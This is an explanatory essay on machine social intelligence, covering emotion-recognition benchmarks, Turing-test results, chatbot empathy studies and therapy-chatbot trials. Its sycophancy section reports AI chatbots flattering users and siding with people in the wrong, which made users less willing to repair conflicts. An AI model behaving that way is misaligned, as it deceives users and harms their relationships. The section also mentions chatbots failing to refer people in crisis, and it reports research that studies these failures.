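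Barrett's group later studied how famous actors portray emotions. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and that similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion. If anger had one fixed expression, a scowl, actors should scowl when they play angry characters and only then. Actors perform for an audience, so one would expect them to exaggerate the standard expressions if anyone did, though good actors may avoid clichés.

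Other psychologists disagree. Dacher Keltner, of the University of California, Berkeley, had already co-written an article defending the Darwinian tradition in response to an earlier newspaper essay by Barrett. He objected that she was undermining the evidence that people interpret facial expressions in universal ways, and that such disputes belonged in scientific journals. MindBlog's *Variability, not stereotypical expressions, in facial portraying of emotional states* (2021) notes that Keltner, Alan Cowen and colleagues have since used a new method of their own and reached the opposite conclusion from Barrett's, though the blog expresses some reservations about their work.

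The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Smiles could be more common at happy moments worldwide and still be weak evidence about one person at one moment. Owen needs to know about Ruth on this particular evening, and an average over thousands of faces is little help with that. The same problem affects the emotion-sensing products that companies want to put in cars and call centres.

If Barrett and colleagues are right, even a perfect observer could not always name an emotion from a face alone, so a machine that scores below 100 percent may still do as well as people. A fair test would compare it with a person who has the same evidence. Besides seeing the face, people usually know the situation and often the person.

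*Social Signal Bench* shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. At least three trained raters labelled each clip, but their agreement on some signals was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.19 for interest and 0.25 for stress. Ravi and colleagues therefore designed a score that gives more weight to signals the raters were confident about, and partial credit for near misses such as "confusion" instead of "uncertainty". The best general-purpose model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9 on video. Five trained raters, working separately on a sample of the clips, averaged 38.9.

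These scores do not show that machines now read people better than trained observers do. The answer key combines the judgements of several raters, who could also see the surrounding conversation. The five raters in the comparison saw only the short clip and lost marks whenever they disagreed with the group. A model can outscore each of them by learning what raters typically say. Ravi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the rater average as a ceiling and do not rank it against the models. Muse Spark's score also falls within the margin of error on the human score, 34.9 to 42.6.

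This kind of answer key records what observers perceive, which may differ from what the person feels. The robot-tray study avoids this problem because anyone can check whether a passer-by took something from the tray. For feelings, the closest equivalent is the person's own account, which is not always honest. If the key were Ruth's answer to Owen, a machine that guessed she was humiliated would be marked wrong.

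## Do machines behave well in conversation, conflict and persuasion?

A machine that read Ruth's face and voice correctly would still have to decide what to say to her and deal with her answer. The conduct standard is about how well it does this with real people, and researchers have so far tested only parts of it. They have studied whether people can tell a machine from a person in a text chat, how different machines' replies compare, whether a machine can pick the argument that will change somebody's mind, and how its advice affects people who have quarrelled with someone.

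### Passing for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Chat programs failed at such games for decades, including the Loebner Prize.

Language models can now pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 284 people, some of them students at the University of California San Diego and the rest recruited online. In each game, an interrogator had two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and both tried to come across as the real person. The interrogator had up to five minutes before choosing which one was the person, and a typical game contained eight messages.

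In a simpler version of the test, the interrogator talks to only one witness and can call every witness human. In the three-way version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to choose which is human, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen half the time. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human.

| Machine | Instructions | Five-minute chats | Fifteen-minute chats |
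|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | None | 23% | 17% |

The minimal instructions told a model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background on the game and recent news. The persona instructions also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Students picked the model as the human over a fellow student 69 percent of the time, although they could have asked both witnesses about life on campus.

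Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. Working out what a situation calls for is a large part of social intelligence, and here the researchers did it for the models. But every AI system needs some instructions, and developers could train the same behaviour into the models. The researchers also didn't test GPT-5 without the persona, so newer models may need less help.

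Jones and Bergen explain that a machine could win more than half its games against real people because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be AI. Bad manners can therefore make a witness seem human, and the human witnesses might have done better if they too had been given a character to play.

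Most interrogators tested social qualities. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 percent, but about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective approaches, probably because models have learned from so much writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

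Passing the Turing test shows that a machine resembles a person in a short chat, but it doesn't show that the machine is good company, since many people aren't. Owen would pass easily on an evening when he had made Ruth miserable. The test misses this because the interrogator brings no real trouble to the conversation, has no history with the witness and doesn't have to live with the result.

A longer test would be harder for a machine. GPT-5's result in the fifteen-minute games was barely distinguishable from chance, so interrogators still could not pick out the human. Jones and Bergen suggest sessions of an hour or more and judges who are experts in AI or psychology, and a well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor calls for two-hour interviews. Expertise may help less than expected, since interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no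 better at spotting them.

### How models' replies rank against each other

A more direct way to judge conduct is to put a model in a difficult conversation and ask people whether they like what it says. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) did this with 15 models, 5,702 invented situations and 17,676 human votes. In one situation, the model plays Alex, whose company has just raised money and who meets his former colleague Jamie in a café. Jamie, whose department is losing staff, mentions that he has worked three weekends in a row, and the model has to reply.

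Each model first wrote the character's private thoughts about what both people felt, wanted and believed, then gave a reply of one to three sentences. At least three trained annotators compared two models' answers without knowing which models had written them. They could prefer either answer or call both good or both poor, and the majority view decided the result.

Wang and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. In its standard form, a model rated *A* should beat a model rated *B* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time. After each contest the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. With a typical setting, the favourite in this example would gain about 12 points for a win and lose about 20 for a loss.

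The ratings only show how the models compare with each other, since adding 200 points to every model would leave every prediction the same. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 came top with similar scores, but they could all be excellent or all be clumsy. The annotators had no human-written replies to rank, so the leaderboard cannot show whether the best model would do better or worse in the café than the median adult.

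The annotators' guidelines also told them not to reward a compromise that solved the immediate problem but made the character look weak and did harm later. Many people would agree with that standard, though some families and workplaces rely on such compromises. All three annotators agreed in 39 percent of cases, and two out of three agreed in another 53 percent. That is far more agreement than random voting would produce, but personal taste could still have affected many of the judgements. Wang and colleagues are also mostly Alibaba employees, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the situations.

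The models' social rankings did not simply follow their skill at mathematics or coding. Qwen3.5-397B ranked well below Qwen3-Max despite being about as good on technical tests, and GLM-5 fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same way. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, meaning nearly unrelated to it. Two pairs of models can't support a claim that strong, and small models, which tend to be weaker at everything, ranked at the bottom. A safer conclusion is that technical skill does not guarantee social skill. The rankings also changed with the kind of situation, so a model that handles friendship well may be a poor choice for advice about a boss.

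### Do models understand people better than they act?

Wang and colleagues argue that models' main weakness is acting on what they understand. Annotators had to explain their votes, and six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned behaviour, such as calming a conflict or continuing until an issue is resolved. Most of these comments were negative.

But annotators may mention behaviour most because they care about it most. Their guidelines encouraged this by crediting a model for correctly understanding somebody's feelings only if that led to a better reply. Comments about the models' understanding were mostly negative too. It also seems harsh to fault a three-sentence reply for not seeing a matter through. Still, Lv and colleagues provide some support for the finding, since the models they found best at naming emotions were not the best at replying to people in distress.

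Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, tested both abilities on the same real conversations and included people for comparison. The conversations came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to comments that change their minds. For each of 200 discussions, the researchers took one comment that had won a delta and one that hadn't, and models had to decide which was more persuasive.

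In a separate task, the models read the original post and one of the comments, then predicted the poster's reaction by choosing from four descriptions of what the poster would believe, feel or intend in the next reply. The models were not shown that reply.

| Task | Guessing | Best model | Average of three people | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the persuasive comment | 50% | 76% (Qwen3.5-397B) | 60% | 75% |
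| Predicting belief | 25% | 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 70% | 85% |
| Predicting emotion | 25% | 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 60% | 65% |
| Predicting intent | 25% | 80.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 72.5% | 85% |

The best models scored higher than the average person on everything except emotion. Their largest lead was in choosing the comment, so on these figures acting was not their weak point. But the human figures are very unreliable, because they come from three computer science students who judged only 20 pairs of comments and 40 questions of every other kind. One student got 8 of the 20 pairs right, fewer than the 10 expected from guessing. The best got 15, and one more correct answer would have put that student ahead of every model.

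Models could also have used length as a shortcut, because comments that changed minds tended to be longer. Always choosing the longer comment would have scored 65.5 percent. When Zamani and colleagues removed the discussions where the comments differed most in length, Qwen's score fell from 76 to 71 percent. The emotion questions have a different weakness because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer key by interpreting what each poster said next. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with one another less about emotions than about beliefs.

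One result suggests that understanding people's reactions and choosing what will persuade them are partly separate skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was better than both of its predecessors at predicting posters' reactions but worse than both at choosing the persuasive comment. It chose correctly 62 percent of the time, less often than it would have by counting words.

Choosing between two finished comments is much easier than writing one. Being persuasive is also an uncertain sign of good conduct, because a con artist would do well on this task and a good friend sometimes decides not to press an argument.

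Results that rely on AI judges deserve extra caution. Wang and colleagues had four language models judge 152 of their comparisons. The models matched human experts' verdicts 43 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a human annotator and 25 percent for random guessing among the four possible verdicts. Models that are poor at recognising a good reply may also be poor at giving one, though people often recognise good writing that they couldn't have produced.

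### Why chatbots flatter

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users or flattering them more than they deserve. It can be a social failure even when every sentence is kind. If Ruth has shouted at a colleague and asks whether she was right to, she probably needs to hear about how the colleague felt.

The likely cause is that developers train chatbots on people's approval. They collect reactions to a model's replies, such as a thumbs-up, and adjust the model to give more replies like the popular ones. Suppose people approve of 60 percent of replies that take their side in a quarrel and 50 percent of equally sensible replies that don't. No single rating would look wrong, but over many thousands of ratings, the difference would train the model to take the user's side more often.

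OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits this account. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, but soon withdrew the update because it had made the model too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's admission that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

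According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers noticed before launch that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial liked it. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it measured the same user approval that had caused it. The new training signal from users' ratings had also weakened other training signals.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

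The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

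The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer was that "your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

When people answered general requests for advice, 39 percent of the answers that took a clear position approved of what the asker had done or planned to do. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48 percent higher. This seems to mean percentage points and, if so, the models' rate was about 87 percent.

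They then tested what such replies do to people. In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed what they had done, about as readily as commercial models do, and the other half got one that disapproved. Afterwards, those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise try to repair things, a fall of 10 percent.

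The effect was larger when people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. Their willingness to repair it was 28 percent lower in one experiment and 21 percent lower in another. In messages to the other person, 50 percent of participants who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

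People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13 percent more inclined to come back. A developer who trains on ratings, or who wants people to return, therefore has a reason to leave the flattery in.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference could come partly from disapproving chatbots making people readier to apologise, and nobody knows what the same people would have done without any advice. The researchers also couldn't check who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured only what people intended just after the chat, and they may have acted differently the following week.

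In ELEPHANT, a test presented in 2026, researchers give a model the same moral conflict from each side in turn, which partly avoids having to decide who is right. *When the market asks no price* reports that models told both sides they were in the right in 48 percent of cases. This is almost the reverse of the result of the study of students' gratitude, where models gave much the same rating whichever side they took. Perhaps the results differ because nobody in the gratitude study was asking for support.

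### People flatter too

*Characterizing the spiral* describes sycophancy as a human social behaviour that models may have picked up through training on people's feedback. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people AI-written replies but told some of them that the author was a person. Although readers trusted the supposed human more, the flattery reduced their willingness to reconcile by about the same amount in both cases. A flattering friend could therefore do Ruth the same harm as a flattering chatbot.

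The comparison with Reddit also makes people look tougher than they usually are. Contributors to that forum are anonymous strangers who come to judge, and they lose nothing by being blunt. The human approval rate on the 2,000 disputes was zero only because the researchers had selected posts with a guilty verdict. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the human standard, but those workers are strangers too. If Ruth told Owen about shouting at her colleague, he would very likely take her side, at least at first.

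A fair comparison would randomly assign people in the middle of a real quarrel to talk it over with either a chatbot or the friend they would normally tell. Somebody who had heard both sides would judge the advice. Several months later, researchers would ask both parties to the quarrel whether they had made up and whether they were glad of it. The delay matters because a friend can be supportive at first and raise the awkward question a few days later, and a study of one conversation would record the early support as flattery. The friends would have to be ordinary people rather than counsellors for the study to compare chatbots with the median adult.

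Friends might flatter as much as chatbots do, in which case chatbots would match the median adult on this point while still giving bad advice. Ruth could also ask a second friend, who might disagree with the first, whereas a chatbot trained to please her would probably take her side again if she asked again.

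## Do people feel understood by machines, and are they helped?

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot about her performance review instead of telling Owen. She might find its reply warm and perceptive but still wish the same words had come from a person, and neither reaction would show whether she will feel better next month. Researchers have measured how people rate such replies, whether they would rather hear from a person or a machine, and whether they benefit. The benefit matters most under the conduct standard, but headline writers often treat a good rating as proof that people prefer hearing from machines and benefit from it.

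Recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults and 13 percent of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Researchers at Leiden University (2026) surveyed 4,600 people in several European countries and found that users mostly wanted help with stress and anxiety, and often with their relationships. Chatbots are usually free and are available in the middle of the night.

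### How empathic do the replies seem?

People tend to rate machines' replies highly. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) showed 224 people in Germany two answers to a real health-forum question, one from a physiotherapist and one from ChatGPT-4. Readers scored each answer from one to five on points such as whether it showed an understanding of the patient's fears. Over the five empathy questions, 86 percent scored ChatGPT higher and 5 percent scored the physiotherapist higher. The median scores were 4.4 for ChatGPT and 2.6 for the physiotherapist.

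The physiotherapist wrote only about 55 words, though, recommending a back-care programme, while ChatGPT wrote about 290, in three numbered sections with instructions for exercises. Readers' ratings differed most on whether the reply was an appropriate length, so some of what they took for empathy may have been thoroughness. Everyone also read the physiotherapist's answer first. Schulz and colleagues think this order would have hurt ChatGPT if anything, but a full answer may well look kinder straight after a curt one. Because the study used only one question and one physiotherapist, it mainly shows that a professional's quick reply can seem cold.

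In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to descriptions of personal experiences. Participants found AI's replies more compassionate than those of people who were trying to be kind, including, in one experiment, trained crisis responders. The result held when participants knew who had written each reply.

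The Harvard psychologist Amit Goldenberg and his colleagues asked people and ChatGPT-4 to describe upsetting events, such as a friend forgetting a promised birthday dinner, in a better light. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's versions as more effective, empathic and novel than 80 percent of the human ones. A model that OpenAI retired in 2025 was therefore already better at this task than the median adult.

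Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, has a fairly mundane explanation for such results. When many people guess a cow's weight, their average is usually closer than most of the single guesses, because individual errors cancel out. Similarly, a language model has learned from the consoling words of huge numbers of people, and its reply is something like their average, without the clumsy remark any one of them might have made.

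### The friend who wasn't in the study

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Emotion* in which the human messages of support came from other participants, who did not know the person they were comforting. They were responding to everyday situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The study did not test support from friends, although a Russian technology site covered it in July 2026 under the title *Даже ваш лучший друг проигрывает ИИ* ("Even your best friend loses to AI") (Antipov, 2026).

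The five studies, with 1,233 people in all, compared these messages with ones from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In situations involving anger or fear, readers found the models' messages more supportive and felt calmer or happier after them. For sadness, people and models did equally well.

*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, describes two experiments on why the models' messages worked better. In one, with 196 people, acknowledging the reader's feelings did not explain the difference. In the other, with 188 people, the explanation seemed to be specific advice that the reader could act on, such as a breathing technique. This advice worked whether a person or a machine gave it.

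That seems at odds with Lv and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5 gave a neglected wife a structured list of solutions and its replies ranked near the bottom. Perhaps practical steps help more when someone is frightened than when someone is hurt. Sarah Walker of Durham University, a co-author with the Manchester team, pointed out another limit. A chatbot can suggest a walk, but with people, she said, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it."

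### Choosing between two decks

All these studies gave people a reply and asked what they thought of it. In ordinary life, Ruth first has to decide whom to tell. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht therefore let people choose between human and AI empathy in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026).

In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in 16 or 20 situations. In one situation, they go to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it on seven-point scales. In the fourth study, people described six experiences of their own and chose a human or AI to reply to each. They later received two replies, one to an experience for which they had chosen a human and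 one to an experience for which they had chosen AI.

| Study | People choosing | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead on empathy | AI's lead on feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Five student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 points (both combined) | – |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders, and others selected for quality | 62% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
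| 4 | 148 adults, about their own lives | People recruited online | 58% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

People chose the human about three times in five, yet rated the AI replies higher in every study. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". They measured the preference with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares an average effect with the variation between people. The four values were 0.16, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.10, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large. A large value here means that people leaned consistently towards humans, even if they didn't lean far. In the second study, with a value of 0.30, they still chose AI 42 percent of the time.

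Curiosity may explain some of those choices, since anyone with 20 turns has a reason to try both decks. Preferences also varied between people. In the fourth study, 48 percent of people mostly chose humans, 26 percent mostly chose AI and the rest split their choices evenly.

The ratings also have a weakness, because each reply went only to someone who had asked for that source. If people chose AI when they expected it to do well, the ratings would be biased in its favor. Researchers have to assign the source at random to measure its effect on people. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did so, and people rated AI's replies higher there too.

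AI's lead was nearly a full point over the research assistants but only about a fifth of a point over the crisis responders and selected writers. AI had no reliable lead over these better human replies in how connected readers felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed. All the writers were strangers, and Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a reply from somebody close might compare quite differently.

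### The same words with a different label

A preference for humans could come from the words or from knowing who wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that knowledge in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a person had written it and told the others that AI had. Participants who were told a person wrote the replies rated them as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Because the labels were assigned at random, the belief must have caused the difference.

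Most of the effect came from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them (cognitive empathy), but less willing to believe that it feels for them (affective empathy).

Participants were also willing to wait longer for a reply from a human, even though AI would have answered at once, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. Some who thought a person had replied suspected, unprompted, that the person had used AI, and they gave lower ratings. If Ruth suspected that ChatGPT had polished a beautifully worded message from Owen, the message might comfort her less than a clumsy one.

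*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* measured the penalty in an experiment. Labelling medical advice "human" instead of "AI" raised its empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader who saw the human label gave a higher rating than about 61 percent of those who saw the AI label, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as AI's alone.

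A penalty of this size can be smaller than the machine's advantage in wording, which would explain why readers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study still preferred AI when they knew the source. In Goldenberg's research, the label reduced ChatGPT's advantage. The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections* reports a similar pattern for closeness in two randomised trials with 492 people. AI replies could create more closeness than human replies, but they worked best when people thought they were talking to a human.

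Knowing that the listener is a machine sometimes helps. In experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), people feared judgment less after support from AI than after support from a human, and this improved their well-being. Ruth is humiliated, so she might find it easier to tell a chatbot exactly what her manager said.

### Are people better off weeks later?

Clinical trials follow people for longer. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) enrolled 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth team had trained on dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The other 104 went on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its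 users every day for four weeks. For the next four, they could still talk to it but had to start the conversation themselves.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19 percent in the eating disorder group. These figures compare users with themselves at the start of the trial. People often look for help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. If depression symptoms had fallen by 20 percent among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot could account for only the other 31 points.

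The waiting list therefore allows the trial to show cause and effect. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more among Therabot's users than among those waiting, at both four and eight weeks, so having access to Therabot helped.

It is less clear which part of the experience helped. Users also had a daily reminder, the attention of a research team and the hope that comes with starting treatment, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. A control group with a simpler app and the same reminders would help isolate the effect of the conversation. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of good outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist. Heinz and colleagues recommend both comparisons for future trials.

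Staff also supervised the chatbot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The same result might not hold for an ordinary chatbot that nobody supervises.

Many of Therabot's users became attached to it even though they knew it was software. They sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days, and rated their bond with it, meaning trust and a sense of working together, about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. So even if labeling a single reply as AI-written weakens its effect, people can still feel understood by a machine and benefit from it.

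Other trials have found similar but less consistent results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial of such a chatbot, students who used Woebot for two weeks improved about 0.44 standard deviations more on depression than students who got only information, but no more on anxiety. Evidence on language models is still scarce. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review from August 2026, identified only 10 studies of treatment support, and half of them used written cases.

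### Warm but unskilled

In a 2026 study, psychologists scored a chatbot's live therapy sessions on a scale used for human therapists. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the chatbot could hold a basic therapeutic conversation and in some respects performed much like human practitioners. It was notably good at empathy, but it struggled to apply the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy consistently and to adapt them to the person it was talking to.

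Expressing empathy is easier for a machine than using a therapeutic technique well, even though techniques are in the textbooks and warmth is supposed to be the human part. An empathic sentence only has to suit the last few things somebody said. To use a technique well, a therapist has to form an idea of what keeps this particular patient stuck, test it with questions and drop it if it is wrong.

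An earlier comparison found the same weakness in ChatGPT-3.5, a much older model. Human therapists did better at setting an agenda, asking for feedback and applying techniques, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*. For guided discovery, which means asking questions that lead patients to their own conclusions, 24 percent of raters gave the humans a high score and 12 percent gave ChatGPT one. The two got similar ratings for understanding what the patient was going through.

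A chatbot's failure to act on the distress it detects is most serious in an emergency. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at detecting distress but often failed to refer people to help. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it offered a button to call an emergency or crisis line, and developers could presumably add the same to any chatbot. It is harder to say what a chatbot should do in the many cases that are worrying but not clearly emergencies, which is partly why Heinz thinks none is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

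### Companions and offline friendships

Although eight weeks is long for a trial, friendships can last much longer. Some chatbots, such as Replika, are made for friendship or even romance. Wenger and colleagues showed participants only one-off replies and left open how the value of a machine's empathy changes over repeated conversations.

A single survey could not settle whether AI friends make people lonely. Even if it found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, lonely people might be more likely to look for an AI friend, or something else, such as moving to a new town, might lead to both. Surveying the same people again a year later could show whether the loneliness or the AI friend came first, but it would not rule out a third cause. The clearest test would be to give a random half of a group of volunteers an AI companion for six months, then ask all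 of them how lonely they felt and how often they had seen their friends.

An effect in either direction is plausible. A chatbot might give a shy person practice in talking about feelings, and ElliQ, a social robot for older adults, prompts its users to contact their families. But Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who take every problem to AI never learn to handle problems themselves. He and Thornton also worry that a chatbot's flattery may make human friends, who sometimes disagree, seem like hard work.

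AI companions may also affect people who never use them. In four experiments, Shastry and Gray (2026, *Go Cry to Gpt*) found that people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting someone in distress to ChatGPT. They also asked fewer empathic questions, were less inclined to help and spent less time comforting others. If Owen thought a chatbot would comfort Ruth better, he might not knock on her door. The experiments used short-term measures, and nobody knows how much this attitude changes a friendship over a year.

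### Why would people want the lower-rated reply?

Rubin and colleagues found that people preferred replies presented as human even though a machine had written all of them, so better wording would not remove that preference. People may also prefer human empathy because machines are worse in ways that ratings miss. Machines flatter, adapt poorly to individuals, and can't join someone on a walk. These are good reasons to choose a friend, but they can't explain the preference in that study.

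The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the label studies, thinks people are responding to what they can predict from empathy. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that one person's empathy leads another to expect closeness and commitment later on. When Owen gives up his evening for Ruth, she learns that he will probably be there next time. A chatbot gives up nothing to be kind, so its kindness carries no such information. On this view, the preference for human empathy is reasonable whether or not real empathy requires feeling.

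Some evidence fits Perry's account well. In experiments she described in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), people who thought a human had made more effort also reported more empathy, trust and support. Wenger and colleagues found in two of their studies that perceived effort mattered more for human replies than for AI ones. But their participants also thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, which is odd if effort is the reason for preferring humans. The participants may have judged effort by length and polish, as if a person had written everything.

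A bigger difficulty is that the human writers in these experiments were strangers whom the participants would never meet. Participants still preferred a stranger's sympathy, though they had no reason to expect more of it later. Perry could reply that people learn to value human sympathy from friends and family and carry the habit over to strangers. If so, the preference should be much stronger when the choice is between a chatbot and a friend, which researchers could test.

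The preference may also fade as people get used to machines. Wenger and colleagues note that people avoid AI advice on many subjects, not only emotional ones, and that good experiences with AI can reduce this aversion. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to an earlier article by Perry, argues that attitudes are a poor guide to value. For example, some people avoid therapy that would help them because they distrust psychologists.

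So far there is little sign that the preference for human empathy is fading. Frequent users of AI were no more likely than others to choose its empathy, Cameron said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026). Younger and older participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies also chose humans almost equally often. The students in the second study, who were 19 on average, did so 58 percent of the time, and the adults in the first, who were 37 on average, did so 57 percent of the time. Neither comparison follows the same people over time, and even the students grew up before chatbots were common. Children who have talked to chatbots since they were small may choose differently.

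## Can something without feelings or a body match human social understanding?

Even if people got used to sympathy from machines, some philosophers and scientists would still say that machines can't really sympathize. Their objections are the main reason to think that the gap will never close, rather than just close late, because faster chips and more training data wouldn't resolve them.

### Does empathy require feeling?

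In medicine, empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", according to Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*. Their case that it is impossible goes roughly like this:

1. Empathising with a patient means imagining how her situation feels to her, guided by an emotional response to her as she talks.
2. This takes attention that somebody directs at her because they want to help.
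3. An AI system has no emotions and doesn't want anything, so when its replies do help, that is an accident.
4. No AI system can therefore empathise, however powerful it becomes.

They accept that machines may become very good at cognitive empathy, which worries them. Psychopaths can also be good at working out what people feel, but feel no remorse.

Montemayor and colleagues also cite the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle's slogan that simulated thinking may be thinking but simulated feeling can't be feeling. A computer's chess move is a real chess move, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Working out that Ruth is humiliated seems to be like the chess move, since the answer is right or wrong whoever reaches it. Feeling a pang on her behalf is more like the storm. Turkle's slogan therefore doesn't rule out cognitive empathy in machines, and how well they can match human social understanding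 depends largely on which tasks also need affective empathy.

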